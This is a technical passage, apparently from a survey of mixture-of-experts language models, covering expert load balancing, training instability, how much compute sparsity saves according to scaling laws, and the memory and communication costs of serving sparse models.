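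With four experts in perfect balance, every f_i and P_i is 0.25, so N × Σ f_i P_i is 4 × 4 × 0.0625 = 1. If the router sends every token to the first expert with full confidence, the sum has one nonzero term, 1 × 1, and the result is 4. If half the tokens go to the first expert, the rest divide evenly among the other three, and the probabilities match these shares, the result is about 1.33.

The formula needs both quantities because f_i is a count and, like the selection of experts itself, has no slope that training can use, while P_i varies smoothly. The Kempner Institute's *Aux loss and balancing* describes training code that treats f_i as a constant, so the training signal passes only through P_i. The push to lower an expert's probability is then α × N × f_i, which is largest for the busiest expert.

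The weakness is that this push is unrelated to predicting text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, tested penalty coefficients of 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Small values let the routing collapse, and large ones made the model's predictions noticeably worse. Even with the compromise value of 0.001, the busiest expert in a 1-billion-parameter model received 1.72 times its fair share of tokens, averaged over the layers. Probabilities are also an imperfect stand-in for loads, because the router can shift its probabilities, and so change the penalty, without selecting different experts for any token (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*).

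### Capacity limits and the router z-loss

A penalty acts gradually, so a single batch can still overload an expert. The early Google models also set a capacity limit for each expert, usually a little above its fair share of the tokens. Suppose a layer has four experts, a batch has 800 tokens, and each token uses one expert. The fair share is 200 tokens, so a limit of 1.25 times that is 250. If the router assigns 400 tokens to the first expert, that expert processes 250 and drops the other 150. A dropped token skips the experts, and its vector continues along the residual stream unchanged.

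The limit fixes how much memory and computation each processor must reserve, but it wastes some of both. In this example, the layer reserves 1,000 places, fills 650 of them and still leaves 150 tokens without an expert. A higher limit drops fewer tokens but reserves more empty places, and it doesn't fix the cause of the imbalance. Hernanz's models have no limit, so every token reaches its experts and the busiest experts take longer.

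The router z-loss, which Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google proposed in 2022, deals with a numerical problem. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so nothing stops all the scores from drifting upwards together. The z-loss penalises their size:

L_z = average over tokens of (log Σ_i exp(s_i))²

A token with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 has a penalty of 6.0. Adding 10 to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged but raises the penalty to 155.

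Large scores are a problem because of rounding. Between 64 and 128, a 16-bit number format common in training can store only multiples of 0.5. It rounds a score of 98.2 to 98, which makes the exponential of that score in the softmax 18% too low. The z-loss reduces such errors but doesn't balance the experts' loads. Routers that compute scores in a more precise format need it less.

### A bias for selection only

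Wang's team, at DeepSeek and Peking University, balanced the loads without a penalty. The layer adds a bias b_i to each expert's score when it selects experts, but still computes the weights for combining their outputs from the original scores.

A sigmoid turns the same four scores into 0.88, 0.73, 0.52 and 0.27. With k = 2 and no biases, the layer would select the first two experts. If the second expert has been busy and has a bias of −0.15, and the third has been idle and has a bias of +0.10, their adjusted scores are 0.58 and 0.62, so the layer selects the third expert instead of the second. The third expert's weight in the output still comes from its original score of 0.52.

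After each batch, the training program counts the tokens n_i that each expert received and compares them with the average n̄:

b_i ← b_i + u × sign(n̄ − n_i)

Training lowers the bias of an expert with too many tokens by a fixed step u and raises the bias of an expert with too few by the same amount. The token counts come from the previous batch because counts from the current text would carry information about later tokens. Expert choice, in which experts select their tokens, has this flaw. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts it could leak about 50 bits per token, more than enough to identify the next token.

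They trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With a penalty at α = 0.001, the busiest expert carried 1.72 times its fair share of the load in the smaller model and 1.52 times in the larger. Using the bias instead cut both figures to 1.04. It also lowered the loss by about 0.006, a small gain that did not require worse balance. DeepSeek adopted the method for its large models, and Hernanz finds that most recent open models also use it.

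One weakness of this method is that it is sensitive to step size. A step of 0.0001 balanced the loads too slowly at the start of training and a step of 0.01 made them fluctuate near the end, so Wang's team chose 0.001. The bias also balances the loads only on average, because it is the same for every token in a batch. One passage can still overload a few experts while another passage evens out the total. *DeepSeek-V4* therefore combines a bias step of 0.001 with a small auxiliary loss, weighted at 0.0001, that discourages extreme imbalance within single passages.

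Balanced loads also don't show that a model needs all its experts. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) examines Kimi-VL, which reads images as well as text. With the bias in place, the eight experts per layer that image tokens used most handled 27% of image routing. Switching the bias off after training raised this to 54% and cut the number of experts used only for images from 144 to 53, but the model's behaviour didn't change, so balancing had produced much of the apparent specialisation. An audit by Jin and colleagues, which Hernanz describes, found that in some layers of Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 the bias kept the highest-scoring expert from being selected for most tokens, while in DeepSeek-V4-Pro this almost never happened.

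### Setting the bias from the distribution of scores

For Kimi K3, Moonshot replaced the fixed step with Quantile Balancing, which calculates each bias directly. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the aim was to avoid tuning the step size, because a small step adapts slowly and a large one makes the loads oscillate.

Each token has a cutoff, the score that an expert must beat to be selected. An expert's margin for that token is the cutoff minus the expert's score, which is the bias it would need to be selected. If a layer has four experts and selects one for each token, each expert should get two tokens from a batch of eight. If one expert's margins, sorted from lowest to highest, begin −0.3, −0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, any bias between −0.1 and 0.05 gives it exactly two tokens. In general, when a layer selects k of its N experts for each token, the right bias is the k/N quantile of the expert's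 margins, the value below which that fraction of them lies. For K3 the fraction is 16/896, or 1.8%.

The calculation isn't exact, because changing every bias at once also moves the cutoffs. Neurohive reports that the loads settle within a few steps. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's report includes a proof that the method can in theory reach perfect balance. Neitemeier and colleagues, at the German company Aleph Alpha, prove a related result. For any fixed table of scores that divides evenly, some set of biases makes a perfectly balanced assignment a valid top-k choice for every token, although there may be ties. This assignment also has the highest total score of any balanced assignment. But the proof covers one batch with fixed scores, and in training the program applies the new biases to the next batch, which contains different text.

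The tokens of a batch are also spread over many processors, so no single processor has all the margins. Some earlier versions averaged the quantiles from each processor, but the result depends on how the batch is divided. K3 instead adds up histograms of the margins from all processors, so its precision depends on the width of the bars. Neitemeier's team finds the exact quantile with two rounds of counting. The margins are 16-bit numbers, so the first round finds the first eight bits of the quantile and the second finds the rest. For 256 experts, each processor contributes only half a megabyte of counts per layer.

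The team tested this by training a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with six of 256 experts selected for each token. Replacing averaged quantiles with exact ones lowered the busiest expert's load in the worst-balanced layer from 1.92 to 1.74 times its fair share. Predictions improved on all six benchmarks, though barely on one. The team didn't compare exact quantiles with K3's histogram or DeepSeek's fixed step, so the results don't show that they beat the methods large models use. The team also ran each variant only once.

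The local loads are a bigger problem for hardware. Within the small batches that each processor handled, the busiest expert still received 6.4 times its fair share. The team added a training signal that lowers an expert's scores in proportion to its local overload. The version that gave the best predictions cut the local figure to 4.5 but lost about 70% of the improvement in predictions from exact quantiles. In training on 500 billion tokens, the signal cut the local load from 6.1 to 5.2 times the fair share, and average accuracy was slightly higher, at 48.6% against 48.3%. It is therefore unclear whether improving local balance harms performance in a long training run.

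### Trouble in large runs

The American company Arcee AI built the open-weight model Trinity Large with Prime Intellect. The model has 400 billion parameters and selects four of 256 routed experts for each token. In its early runs, the experts collapsed despite load balancing. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) suspected that the cause was the fixed step used to adjust each expert's bias. Even when an expert's load is almost right, its bias moves by the full step, so the biases can never settle, and with more experts the combined movement is larger.

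Their replacement makes the step depend on the size of the error:

step_i = λ × tanh(κ × (n̄ − n_i) / n̄)

The function tanh is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. With Trinity's setting of κ = 2, an expert at twice its fair share gets 96% of the maximum step λ, and an expert 10% above its share gets 20%. The program also averages each step with earlier ones to reduce noise. Limiting the step seems to matter, because a version without the limit balanced the loads quickly at first but made training unstable later.

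The final run covered 17 trillion tokens with no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. But the new rule may not be the reason. According to Hernanz, the developers made six changes at once and did not test them separately. The changes included an auxiliary loss within each passage and six ordinary dense layers at the start of the network instead of three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 384 experts, kept the fixed step and finished training, so a fixed step doesn't always lead to collapse.

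DeepSeek-V4 had a different problem, with repeated loss spikes during training. Returning to an earlier copy of the model helped only temporarily. The developers found that the spikes consistently coincided with outliers (extremely large values) in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse. They used two remedies.

The first, Anticipatory Routing, delays the effect of parameter changes on routing. Normally, each adjustment changes both the vectors in the network and the experts that process them, so a disturbance in one can disturb the other. In this mode, the model processes a batch with its current parameters but uses expert selections made with parameters from some steps earlier. To avoid holding two copies of the model, the program fetches the batch early and stores the selections until they are needed. This adds about 20% to training time while it is on, so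 the program uses it only after a spike. It returns to a slightly earlier point in training, trains in this mode for a while and then switches back to normal routing.

The other remedy, clamping, cuts off extreme values inside the experts. Each expert multiplies two intermediate results together, so the product can be huge when both are large. DeepSeek kept one of these results between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, which limits the size of the product to about 100. DeepSeek reports that neither remedy made the model worse, but says a full theoretical explanation of why they work "remains an open question".

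Hernanz's survey of recent reports describes several similar cases. In preliminary runs of Poolside's Laguna M.1, the experts began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens, one layer after another, until training failed. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first expert layer received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early on and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens, while the figure for the median layer stayed near 1.2. Nvidia noticed this only while investigating a later breakdown in training. Xiaomi froze the router of MiMo-V2.6 during reinforcement learning after one expert reached 16 times its fair share.

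### Muon and the first expert layer

Trinity, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 were all trained with the optimiser Muon, which has largely replaced the older AdamW in large open mixture-of-experts models. AdamW scales the change to each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the change about equally strong in every direction.

Hernanz, in work based on a bachelor's thesis in Madrid, found that Muon made the first expert layer harder to balance, although it might be expected to weaken the feedback loop by giving a rarely used expert adjustments as large as those of a busy one. Muon did even out the adjustments, with the correlation between an expert's load and the size of its adjustments falling from 0.38 to 0.02. But the gap between the first expert layer's largest and smallest bias, which shows how much correction balancing requires, rose from 0.08 to 0.19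 on average.

The cause seems to be the vectors that reach the first router. Under Muon, they had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 (1 means identical directions), compared with 0.07 under AdamW, so every token favoured the same experts. Each bias moves by only 0.001 per step, so the biases took hundreds of steps to correct the imbalance. During that time, the busiest expert averaged four to seven times its fair share. When Hernanz subtracted the average vector from the first router's inputs in the smaller model, the busiest expert's load fell to between 1.11 and 1.16 times its fair share, and the loss barely changed. Halving Muon's learning rate in that model also removed most of the imbalance and slightly improved the loss.

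Developers disagree about which optimiser should train the router. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 appear to use Muon, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses AdamW because Muon made the router unstable early in training. In Hernanz's runs, training the router with AdamW made the expert loads shift more during the first 500 steps and raised the loss slightly, by 0.001 to 0.004. The larger model had ten loss spikes over three runs when AdamW trained only the router, and none when a single optimiser trained the whole network.

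These models use only 55 million and 108 million parameters per token and saw at most 3 billion tokens. Large runs train on thousands of times more tokens, and the imbalance might fade or grow over that span. Jin and colleagues found the same ordering early in training in a model of about 60 billion parameters, but they did only one run per setting. On this evidence, Muon is still worth using, since it lowered the smaller model's loss by 0.08, far more than the effect of changing the router's optimiser.

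### Has instability limited the size of these models?

So far, instability seems to have made large sparse models more expensive without stopping their growth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished training on 33 trillion tokens despite loss spikes, and Kimi released K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Size is also a poor predictor of instability. Trinity collapsed at 400 billion parameters, while *Kimi K2* reports no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion. The model's developers attribute this to a modified version of Muon.

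Instability can force developers to abandon runs, repeat stretches of training and spend more staff time, which matters most to small developers. Arcee made stability a priority because it had little time or computing power to spare. Instability has also influenced model design. Some developers make the first layers of the network dense because expert layers are hard to balance there, although this gives up some of the saving from sparsity.

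The published record probably understates the problem, because companies write reports about models they finished. It consists largely of fixes that worked once, often used together and not tested separately. A developer planning a model several times larger than K3 can't tell from this record which fixes will still work.

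## How much training compute does sparsity save?

A mixture-of-experts model usually reaches a lower loss than a dense model that uses the same computation per token, but it may have a higher loss than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. The estimated savings therefore depend on whether the comparison holds active parameters, total parameters, training compute or memory equal.

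### What to hold equal

*Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (Wael, 2026) compares three small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. The sparse model uses two of four experts per layer. One dense model has as many parameters as the sparse model activates per token, and the other has as many as the sparse model has in total. Wael trained each model on 426 million tokens and repeated each run with three random seeds.

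| Model | Total parameters (millions) | Active parameters (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 14.9 | 14.9 | 1.655 |
| Sparse | 21.1 | 14.8 | 1.579 |
| Large dense | 21.1 | 21.1 | 1.561 |

The sparse model is 0.076 better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters and 0.018 worse than one with the same total number. It achieves about 80% of the larger dense model's improvement over the smaller one, and the larger model needs about 40% more computation per token. During training, the sparse model's lead over the smaller model grew and its gap to the larger one shrank.

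The match is less exact than it looks from the totals. In models this small, the vocabulary table holds more than a third of the parameters. Wael reached the target sizes partly by giving the dense models longer vectors, which also enlarged the table. Outside the table, the sparse model has 7.1 million active parameters and the small dense model has 5.3 million. That difference may explain some of the sparse model's lead.

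If the comparison instead fixes training compute, researchers can choose the model size and amount of text separately for each design, and a sparse model can use the compute it saves per token to train on more tokens. Fixing memory is close to fixing total parameters. DeepSeekMoE, for example, has 16 billion parameters, uses 2.8 billion per token and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. It needs 40% of the dense model's computation per token but more than twice its memory.

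A formula from Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, shows how the answer changes. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens and fitted

L ∝ N^(−0.052) × s^0.018 × n^0.005

where N is the total number of parameters, n is the number of experts per layer, and s is n divided by the number selected. Doubling the experts while selecting the same number doubles s and n and nearly doubles N, so the loss falls by about 2%. Halving the number selected while keeping the same experts doubles only s, so the loss rises by 1.3%. More sparsity therefore helps when it adds parameters and hurts when it only removes computation. In these runs total parameters predicted the loss much better than active parameters did, explaining 93% of its variation (on a logarithmic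 scale) against 64%.

### Does the advantage fade in larger models?

Aidan Clark and colleagues published one of the first scaling laws for sparse models in 2022. They found that sparse models generally beat dense ones, but by less as the models grew. If that trend continued, experts would be of little use in the largest models.

Jakub Krajewski and colleagues disputed this in 2024. According to *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Krajewski's team attributed the earlier result to training every model on the same number of tokens and keeping the experts a constant size. When the team varied both, sparse models beat dense ones at every compute budget.

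The objection about tokens is persuasive, because the Hoffmann formula suggests why the study design would produce the result. The formula has separate penalties for model size and data, and extra experts should mainly reduce the size penalty because they add parameters. If models grow while the amount of training text stays the same, the size penalty shrinks towards zero but the data penalty remains. Extra experts then have less to improve, so their advantage fades even if sparsity works as well as before.

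*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a large study from the Chinese company Ant Group, supports the same explanation. It measured how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training text, for dense models and for a sparse design with about 8% of its experts active. As the budget grows, size and text should grow at roughly equal rates in both designs, but the sparse model should be smaller and train on more text. At 10²² FLOPs, the study's fitted formulas give it half the dense model's computation per token and twice the text. With a fixed dataset, sparse models therefore fall further short of their best performance than dense models do.

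How much extra text a sparse model needs is less certain. In Tian's fits, the best computation per token grows as C^0.50 for sparse models and C^0.54 for dense ones. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an exponent of 0.54 for sparse models. The two teams used different data and designs, so the gap between Tian's exponents may not hold for other models.

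### Sparsity inside the scaling law

Abnar's team, at Apple, treated sparsity as a variable. They defined it as S = (E − K)/E, the share of experts left unused, where E is the number of experts and K the number selected. Their formula extends the dense one:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ)

N is the total number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first three terms have the same form as in Hoffmann's law, and the fourth depends only on sparsity. The fitted λ is negative, so the fourth term shrinks as S approaches 1, which lowers the loss. The last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. The team fitted the formula without any of the S = 0.98 runs, then used those runs to check it.

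The formula describes the tested range but is implausible in the limit. With unlimited parameters and data, the fourth term would remain, so the formula would still predict a higher loss for a dense model than for a sparse one. But a large enough dense network could learn to imitate a sparse one.

When total size was not limited, increasing sparsity lowered the loss at every compute budget tested. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one but fewer active ones, so it could process more tokens with the same compute. The loss fell with sparsity at about the same rate at each budget, which contradicts Clark's finding that the advantage fades with scale, at least within that range.

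When compute and total model size were both fixed, one level of sparsity worked best. Making a model sparser reduces its computation per token, so it can train on more text with the same budget. This helps a model that is large for its budget, which would see too little text if it were dense, but it leaves a small model with too little computation per token. The best level of sparsity therefore rises with model size. The paper contradicts itself on how the best level changes when the budget grows and model size stays fixed, as it falls in one passage and rises in another. A fall fits the rest of the argument better, because a larger budget makes a model of fixed size smaller relative to its budget.

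These results make it plausible that a sparse model could outperform a dense one even with the same total parameters. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) examines the case where parameters, compute and data are all equal. It reports that, with total parameters and compute fixed, a carefully designed sparse model can beat its dense counterpart. Keeping the data equal is harder, because a sparse model that uses a fifth of its parameters for each token can train on about five times as many tokens with the same compute. It therefore needs either more text or repeated passes over the same text.

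This is consistent with Wael's result, in which the dense model won at equal total parameters, because Wael trained both models on the same number of tokens and the dense model therefore used more compute. In practice, a sparse model needs a good design and a long training run to beat a dense model that uses the same amount of memory. Jan Ludziejewski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a joint law for dense and sparse models. According to Tian's team, under that law sparse models do better even when memory or total parameters are limited.

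Models that use the same compute can need very different amounts of memory. Wan's team trained more than 670 sparse models on budgets of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Three of their designs used nearly the same compute per token but ranged from 5.3 to 10.0 billion parameters. Every model selected 8 of 288 experts, and the team varied how the parameters were divided between the experts and the attention and dense layers. Loss barely changed as the ratio of total to active parameters went from 18 to 25. A developer can therefore save memory by choosing a ratio near 18, with almost no increase in loss. But this doesn't show that a ratio of 25 is sparse enough, because the team never changed the number of experts.

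### The sevenfold result

To measure the saving directly, Tian's team defines efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach it. A leverage of 2 means the sparse model needs half as much compute.

The study covered over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. Its main experiments used budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and changed one design choice at a time. In one set, the number of selected experts stayed fixed while the pool grew from 2 experts to 256. At every budget, the sparsest setting, with 0.8% of experts active, had the lowest loss. Shared experts and dense early layers made much less difference.

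The fitted law for leverage is

EL = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 log C − 0.117 log G + 0.0167 (log G)²)

C is the training compute and A is the share of experts active, including shared ones. Â is close to A + 0.016, an adjustment that makes the benefit level off when A is very small. G measures how finely the design divides its experts, and equals twice the length of a token's vector divided by the expert's internal width. With logarithms to base 10 for C and base 2 for G, the formula reproduces the team's own predictions. For A = 3.1% and G = 12, Â is 0.047. At 10²⁰ FLOPs the exponent is −0.50 and the leverage 4.6, and at 10²² they are −0.65 and 7.2. (The paper's text calls the coefficient of log C positive, but its table gives −0.0761, and the leverage grows with compute only if the coefficient is negative.)

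To test this, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model, Ling-mini-beta (called MoE-mini in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026), with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01. The sparse model's average benchmark score was slightly higher (45.5 against 44.0), though it did much worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). The team concluded that sparsity had reduced the compute needed by a factor of more than seven.

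The evidence is good but less precise than "over 7 times" suggests. The figure is the ratio of the two models' active parameters, 6.1 to 0.85. The team chose that ratio in advance and tested whether the losses would match. They nearly did, though the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, a loss difference of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to about 16% in dense model size, so the true factor could be between about 6 and 8.

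Both models also trained on far more text than the compute-optimal rule recommends for their size. By the same formula, a dense model with about 14 billion parameters, trained on about 290 billion tokens, would match the 6.1-billion-parameter model with a third less compute. A sparse model with better proportions would presumably save some compute too. The sevenfold figure therefore applies to two models trained on the same amount of text, not to dense and sparse models each trained with the least compute possible. It also counts only FLOPs. The sparse model needs almost three times the memory and has other hardware drawbacks, which the next section covers.

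### The best size for an expert

Krajewski's team found that using more, smaller experts always lowered the loss. Tian's team found that loss was lowest at a G of about 12 and rose beyond it. Tian's team attributes the difference partly to testing smaller experts and partly to tuning the training settings for each budget. Liew and colleagues found a similar optimum, equivalent to a G of about 8 to 16. In Tian's experiments, poor load balancing moved the optimum towards larger experts, because tiny experts help only if the router uses them evenly.

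Large models use coarser experts than this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has a G of 4.7. By Tian's formula, this reduces the leverage by less than a tenth, which is worth accepting if larger experts are easier to balance or run.

*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) cites Tian's finding as a reason to accept somewhat larger experts in its 519-billion-parameter model in return for stable training. The model's compute budget was about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, over 8,000 times the largest budget in Tian's main experiments. Good results from this model wouldn't confirm the law at that scale, because nobody trained a dense counterpart or a version with smaller experts.

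### Moonshot's claim for Kimi K3

Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scales 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this figure combines the effects of changes in architecture, data and training, and the company's announcement doesn't explain how it was measured. Greater sparsity probably explains little of the gain. Counting shared experts, K2 uses 2.3% of its experts for each token and K3 uses 2.0%. That change would save less than 10% of compute according to Tian's formula, though this extrapolates the formula far beyond its tested range. The compressed expert layer may contribute more, but Moonshot gives no separate figure for it. The 2.5-fold claim is therefore weak evidence about the benefits of sparsity, even if it accurately compares the two models.

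### A constant factor or a steeper curve?

For long-run progress, whether the compute saving from sparsity changes with scale matters more than whether it is a factor of 5 or 7. Suppose the dense loss above the floor falls as C^(−b). If a sparse model always needs one-seventh of the compute to reach the same loss, its loss falls with the same exponent b, and its curve is the dense curve shifted sideways on a logarithmic compute axis. If the saving grows as a power of compute, the sparse curve has a larger exponent and the two curves keep moving apart.

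The corrected Hoffmann formula gives b = 0.178 and puts the dense model's loss 0.322 above the floor at 10²² FLOPs. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute, starting with a sparse model that saves a factor of 7 in compute. In the "growing" case, the saving grows by a factor of 1.26 for every tenfold increase in compute, the rate in Tian's law for a model with 3.1% of its experts active. In the "fading" case, it shrinks by the same factor.

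| Case | Loss above floor at 10²² FLOPs | Loss above floor at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Saving at 10²⁴ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.322 | 0.142 | none |
| Sparse, fading | 0.228 | 0.109 | 4.4 times |
| Sparse, constant | 0.228 | 0.100 | 7 times |
| Sparse, growing | 0.228 | 0.092 | 11 times |

Compute itself accounts for most of the improvement in every row. The small differences in loss between the three sparse cases correspond to large differences in compute. To match the sparse model at 10²⁴ FLOPs, a dense model would need 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in the fading case and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in the growing one. If compute budgets grew tenfold every two years, a constant factor of 7 would amount to a fixed head start of about 20 months. In the growing case, the head start would lengthen by about two and a half months with each tenfold increase in compute.

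The theoretical answer so far is that the exponent stays the same. Zoubeirou a Mayaki derives an upper limit on a sparse transformer's error when it learns a smooth function from data that vary in only m underlying directions. Leaving out constants and slowly varying factors, the limit is

N_a^(−2r/m) + N_a/D + R/D

where N_a is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training examples and r measures how smooth the function is. The first term is the error from having too few active parameters, and the second is the error from estimating them with limited data. R is the cost of learning the routing. It grows with k log(eM/k), where M is the number of experts, k the number selected and e the base of natural logarithms. When routing costs are small, the best division of compute gives an error proportional to C^(−r/(r+m)). This is the same exponent as for a dense model, and the number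 of experts doesn't appear in it.

However, this is a worst-case limit on error. It shows that a steeper curve isn't guaranteed, but real models could still have one. The limit also leaves out most of what makes sparse models useful. With four experts selected, going from 16 experts to 64 raises the routing term, k log(eM/k), from about 9.5 to 15, which makes the limit slightly worse. In Zoubeirou a Mayaki's small experiments, the same change cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. The loss did rise with the routing term when there were fewer experts, up to eight for each one selected. The proof assumes nothing about experts learning to specialise, which is the likely source of the gain.

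The experiments mostly suggest that the saving holds steady or grows as compute increases. The clearest case is Tian's law, in which leverage grows roughly as C^0.10 when 3.1% of experts are active. That would make the sparse exponent about 10% larger than the dense one. The Ling-mini-beta test adds some support at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, well above the main experiments. If leverage had stopped growing at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, it would have been about 5, and the Hoffmann formula would put the sparse model's loss about 0.026 above the dense model's. The actual difference was about 0.01. But this is one pair of runs, and the prediction relies on a formula fitted to other data.

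Abnar's results are also consistent with a saving that grows with compute, although the team describes only a benefit that doesn't diminish. They found that sparsity lowers the loss by a similar amount at each compute budget. As the dense curve flattens, a dense model needs a larger multiple of its compute to match that drop. By the Hoffmann formula, lowering the loss by 0.05 takes 1.5 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.8 times at 10²¹. Liew and colleagues tested whether the effect of sparsity depends on total size, and adding that dependence didn't improve their fit. Their runs all used the same number of tokens, so they provide little evidence about what happens when text and size grow together.

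The savings factor is therefore more likely to stay constant or grow slowly than to shrink, but the evidence comes from small models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁵ FLOPs, over 30,000 times the largest budget in Tian's main experiments. For a model with the same share of active experts and the same expert size, Tian's formula gives a leverage of about 17 at that budget. If leverage stopped growing at 10²² FLOPs, it would be about 8. The dense models corresponding to these two estimates, trained on the same text, would have about 850 billion and 400 billion parameters respectively. Training the larger one would take around 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, so developers are unlikely to do so just to settle the question.

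Making models still sparser saves less than the first move away from dense models. V4-Pro already uses only 1.8% of its experts, counting the shared one, and Tian's formula levels off near that point. Even an unlimited pool of experts would not quite double V4-Pro's predicted leverage, from 17 to about 33, and memory would run out long before that. Barret Zoph and colleagues reported in 2022 that gains shrink markedly beyond 256 experts. If the formula is roughly right, today's large models already have most of the saving from sparsity, and further gains depend mainly on whether leverage keeps growing with compute.

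## What does a sparse model cost to run, and who can afford one?

The savings described so far are only in arithmetic. A sparse model also has to keep all its experts in memory, because the router may select any of them for the next token. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and moving tokens between processors takes time. A dense model with the same number of active parameters needs much less memory and less of this traffic, so sparsity saves less in practice than in theory.

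### Memory

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral as an example. It needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model to do the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter one. The gap is much wider in Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. Kimi stores the parameters at 4 bits each, which is half a byte, so the model takes up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

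The storage format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which brings the total to about 1.5 terabytes. Nvidia's B200, a widely used data-centre processor, has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so even a standard server with eight of them has slightly too little. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would take about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit easily on one processor.

Storing parameters at low precision is one way to reduce the memory needed. At 16 bits per parameter, K3 would take 5.6 terabytes. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes 4-bit storage for the routed experts. If the other parameters take 8 bits each, V4-Pro needs roughly 800 gigabytes. The smaller V4-Flash needs roughly 150 gigabytes and fits on a single B200. Each conversation also needs memory for the KV cache (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens), although newer forms of attention have made this cache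 much smaller.

Training takes far more memory than serving. In a common setup with the Muon optimiser, each parameter needs about 12 bytes: 2 for the working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 4 for a running average of past gradients. A model of K3's size would need about 34 terabytes, the memory of almost 190 B200s, not counting the intermediate results stored while processing text.

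### How tokens reach their experts

Expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different processors, solves the memory problem but requires the processors to send data to each other. For example, a layer might have eight experts on four processors, with the router selecting two experts for each token. The first processor holds experts 1 and 2, the second holds experts 3 and 4, and so on. Each processor also has its own copy of the attention matrices and the router, and works on its own share of the text.

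Suppose the first processor is processing the token "tree". It runs attention and then the router, which selects experts 2 and 7. Expert 2 is on the same processor, but expert 7 is on the fourth. The first processor sorts the vectors of all its tokens by destination, and the processors send one another counts of the vectors each will receive. Every processor then sends every other processor the vectors meant for its experts. Engineers call this an all-to-all exchange.

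The fourth processor now has tokens from all four processors. It groups them by expert and runs expert 7 on its whole group at once. A second all-to-all exchange returns the outputs to the processors the tokens came from. The first processor multiplies the two outputs for "tree" by the router's weights and adds the results. The next layer repeats the procedure. During training, the backward pass needs two more exchanges per layer.

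For each token, K3 sends a vector of 3,584 numbers to 16 experts in each of 92 layers, and each expert sends back a vector of the same size. At one byte per number, that is about 10.5 megabytes of traffic per token if all the selected experts are on other processors. The total would be 21 megabytes without K3's compressed expert layer. V4-Pro sends longer vectors to fewer experts, for a total of about 5 megabytes.

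Late data can slow a sparse model more than the volume of data does, because a layer can't finish until the last vector arrives. Amazon engineers Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found that exchanges between servers usually took about the same time, but the slowest took hundreds of times longer. In their tests, spreading the experts over more processors sped up training within a server of eight but slowed it beyond that.

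Developers hide some of this delay by giving processors other work during an exchange. DeepSeek wrote a single program for V4's expert layers that computes, communicates and reads memory at the same time. It also dropped its previous model's limit on how many machines could receive each token.

### Why sparse models suit large providers

A processor must read a parameter from memory before using it, and the read takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single token. Providers therefore process tokens from many users together, so that the tokens share each read. This works well in a dense model, where every token uses every parameter.

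In a sparse model, the tokens in a batch go to different experts. K3 selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, so a batch of T tokens gives each expert an average of

T × 16 / 896 = T / 56 tokens.

It therefore takes 56 tokens to give each expert one token on average. Even then, random routing would leave more than a third of the experts with none.

The table shows how much data the processors must read to generate each token, assuming 4-bit parameters and random routing. It compares K3 with two hypothetical dense models, one with as many parameters as K3 activates per token and one with as many as K3 has in total.

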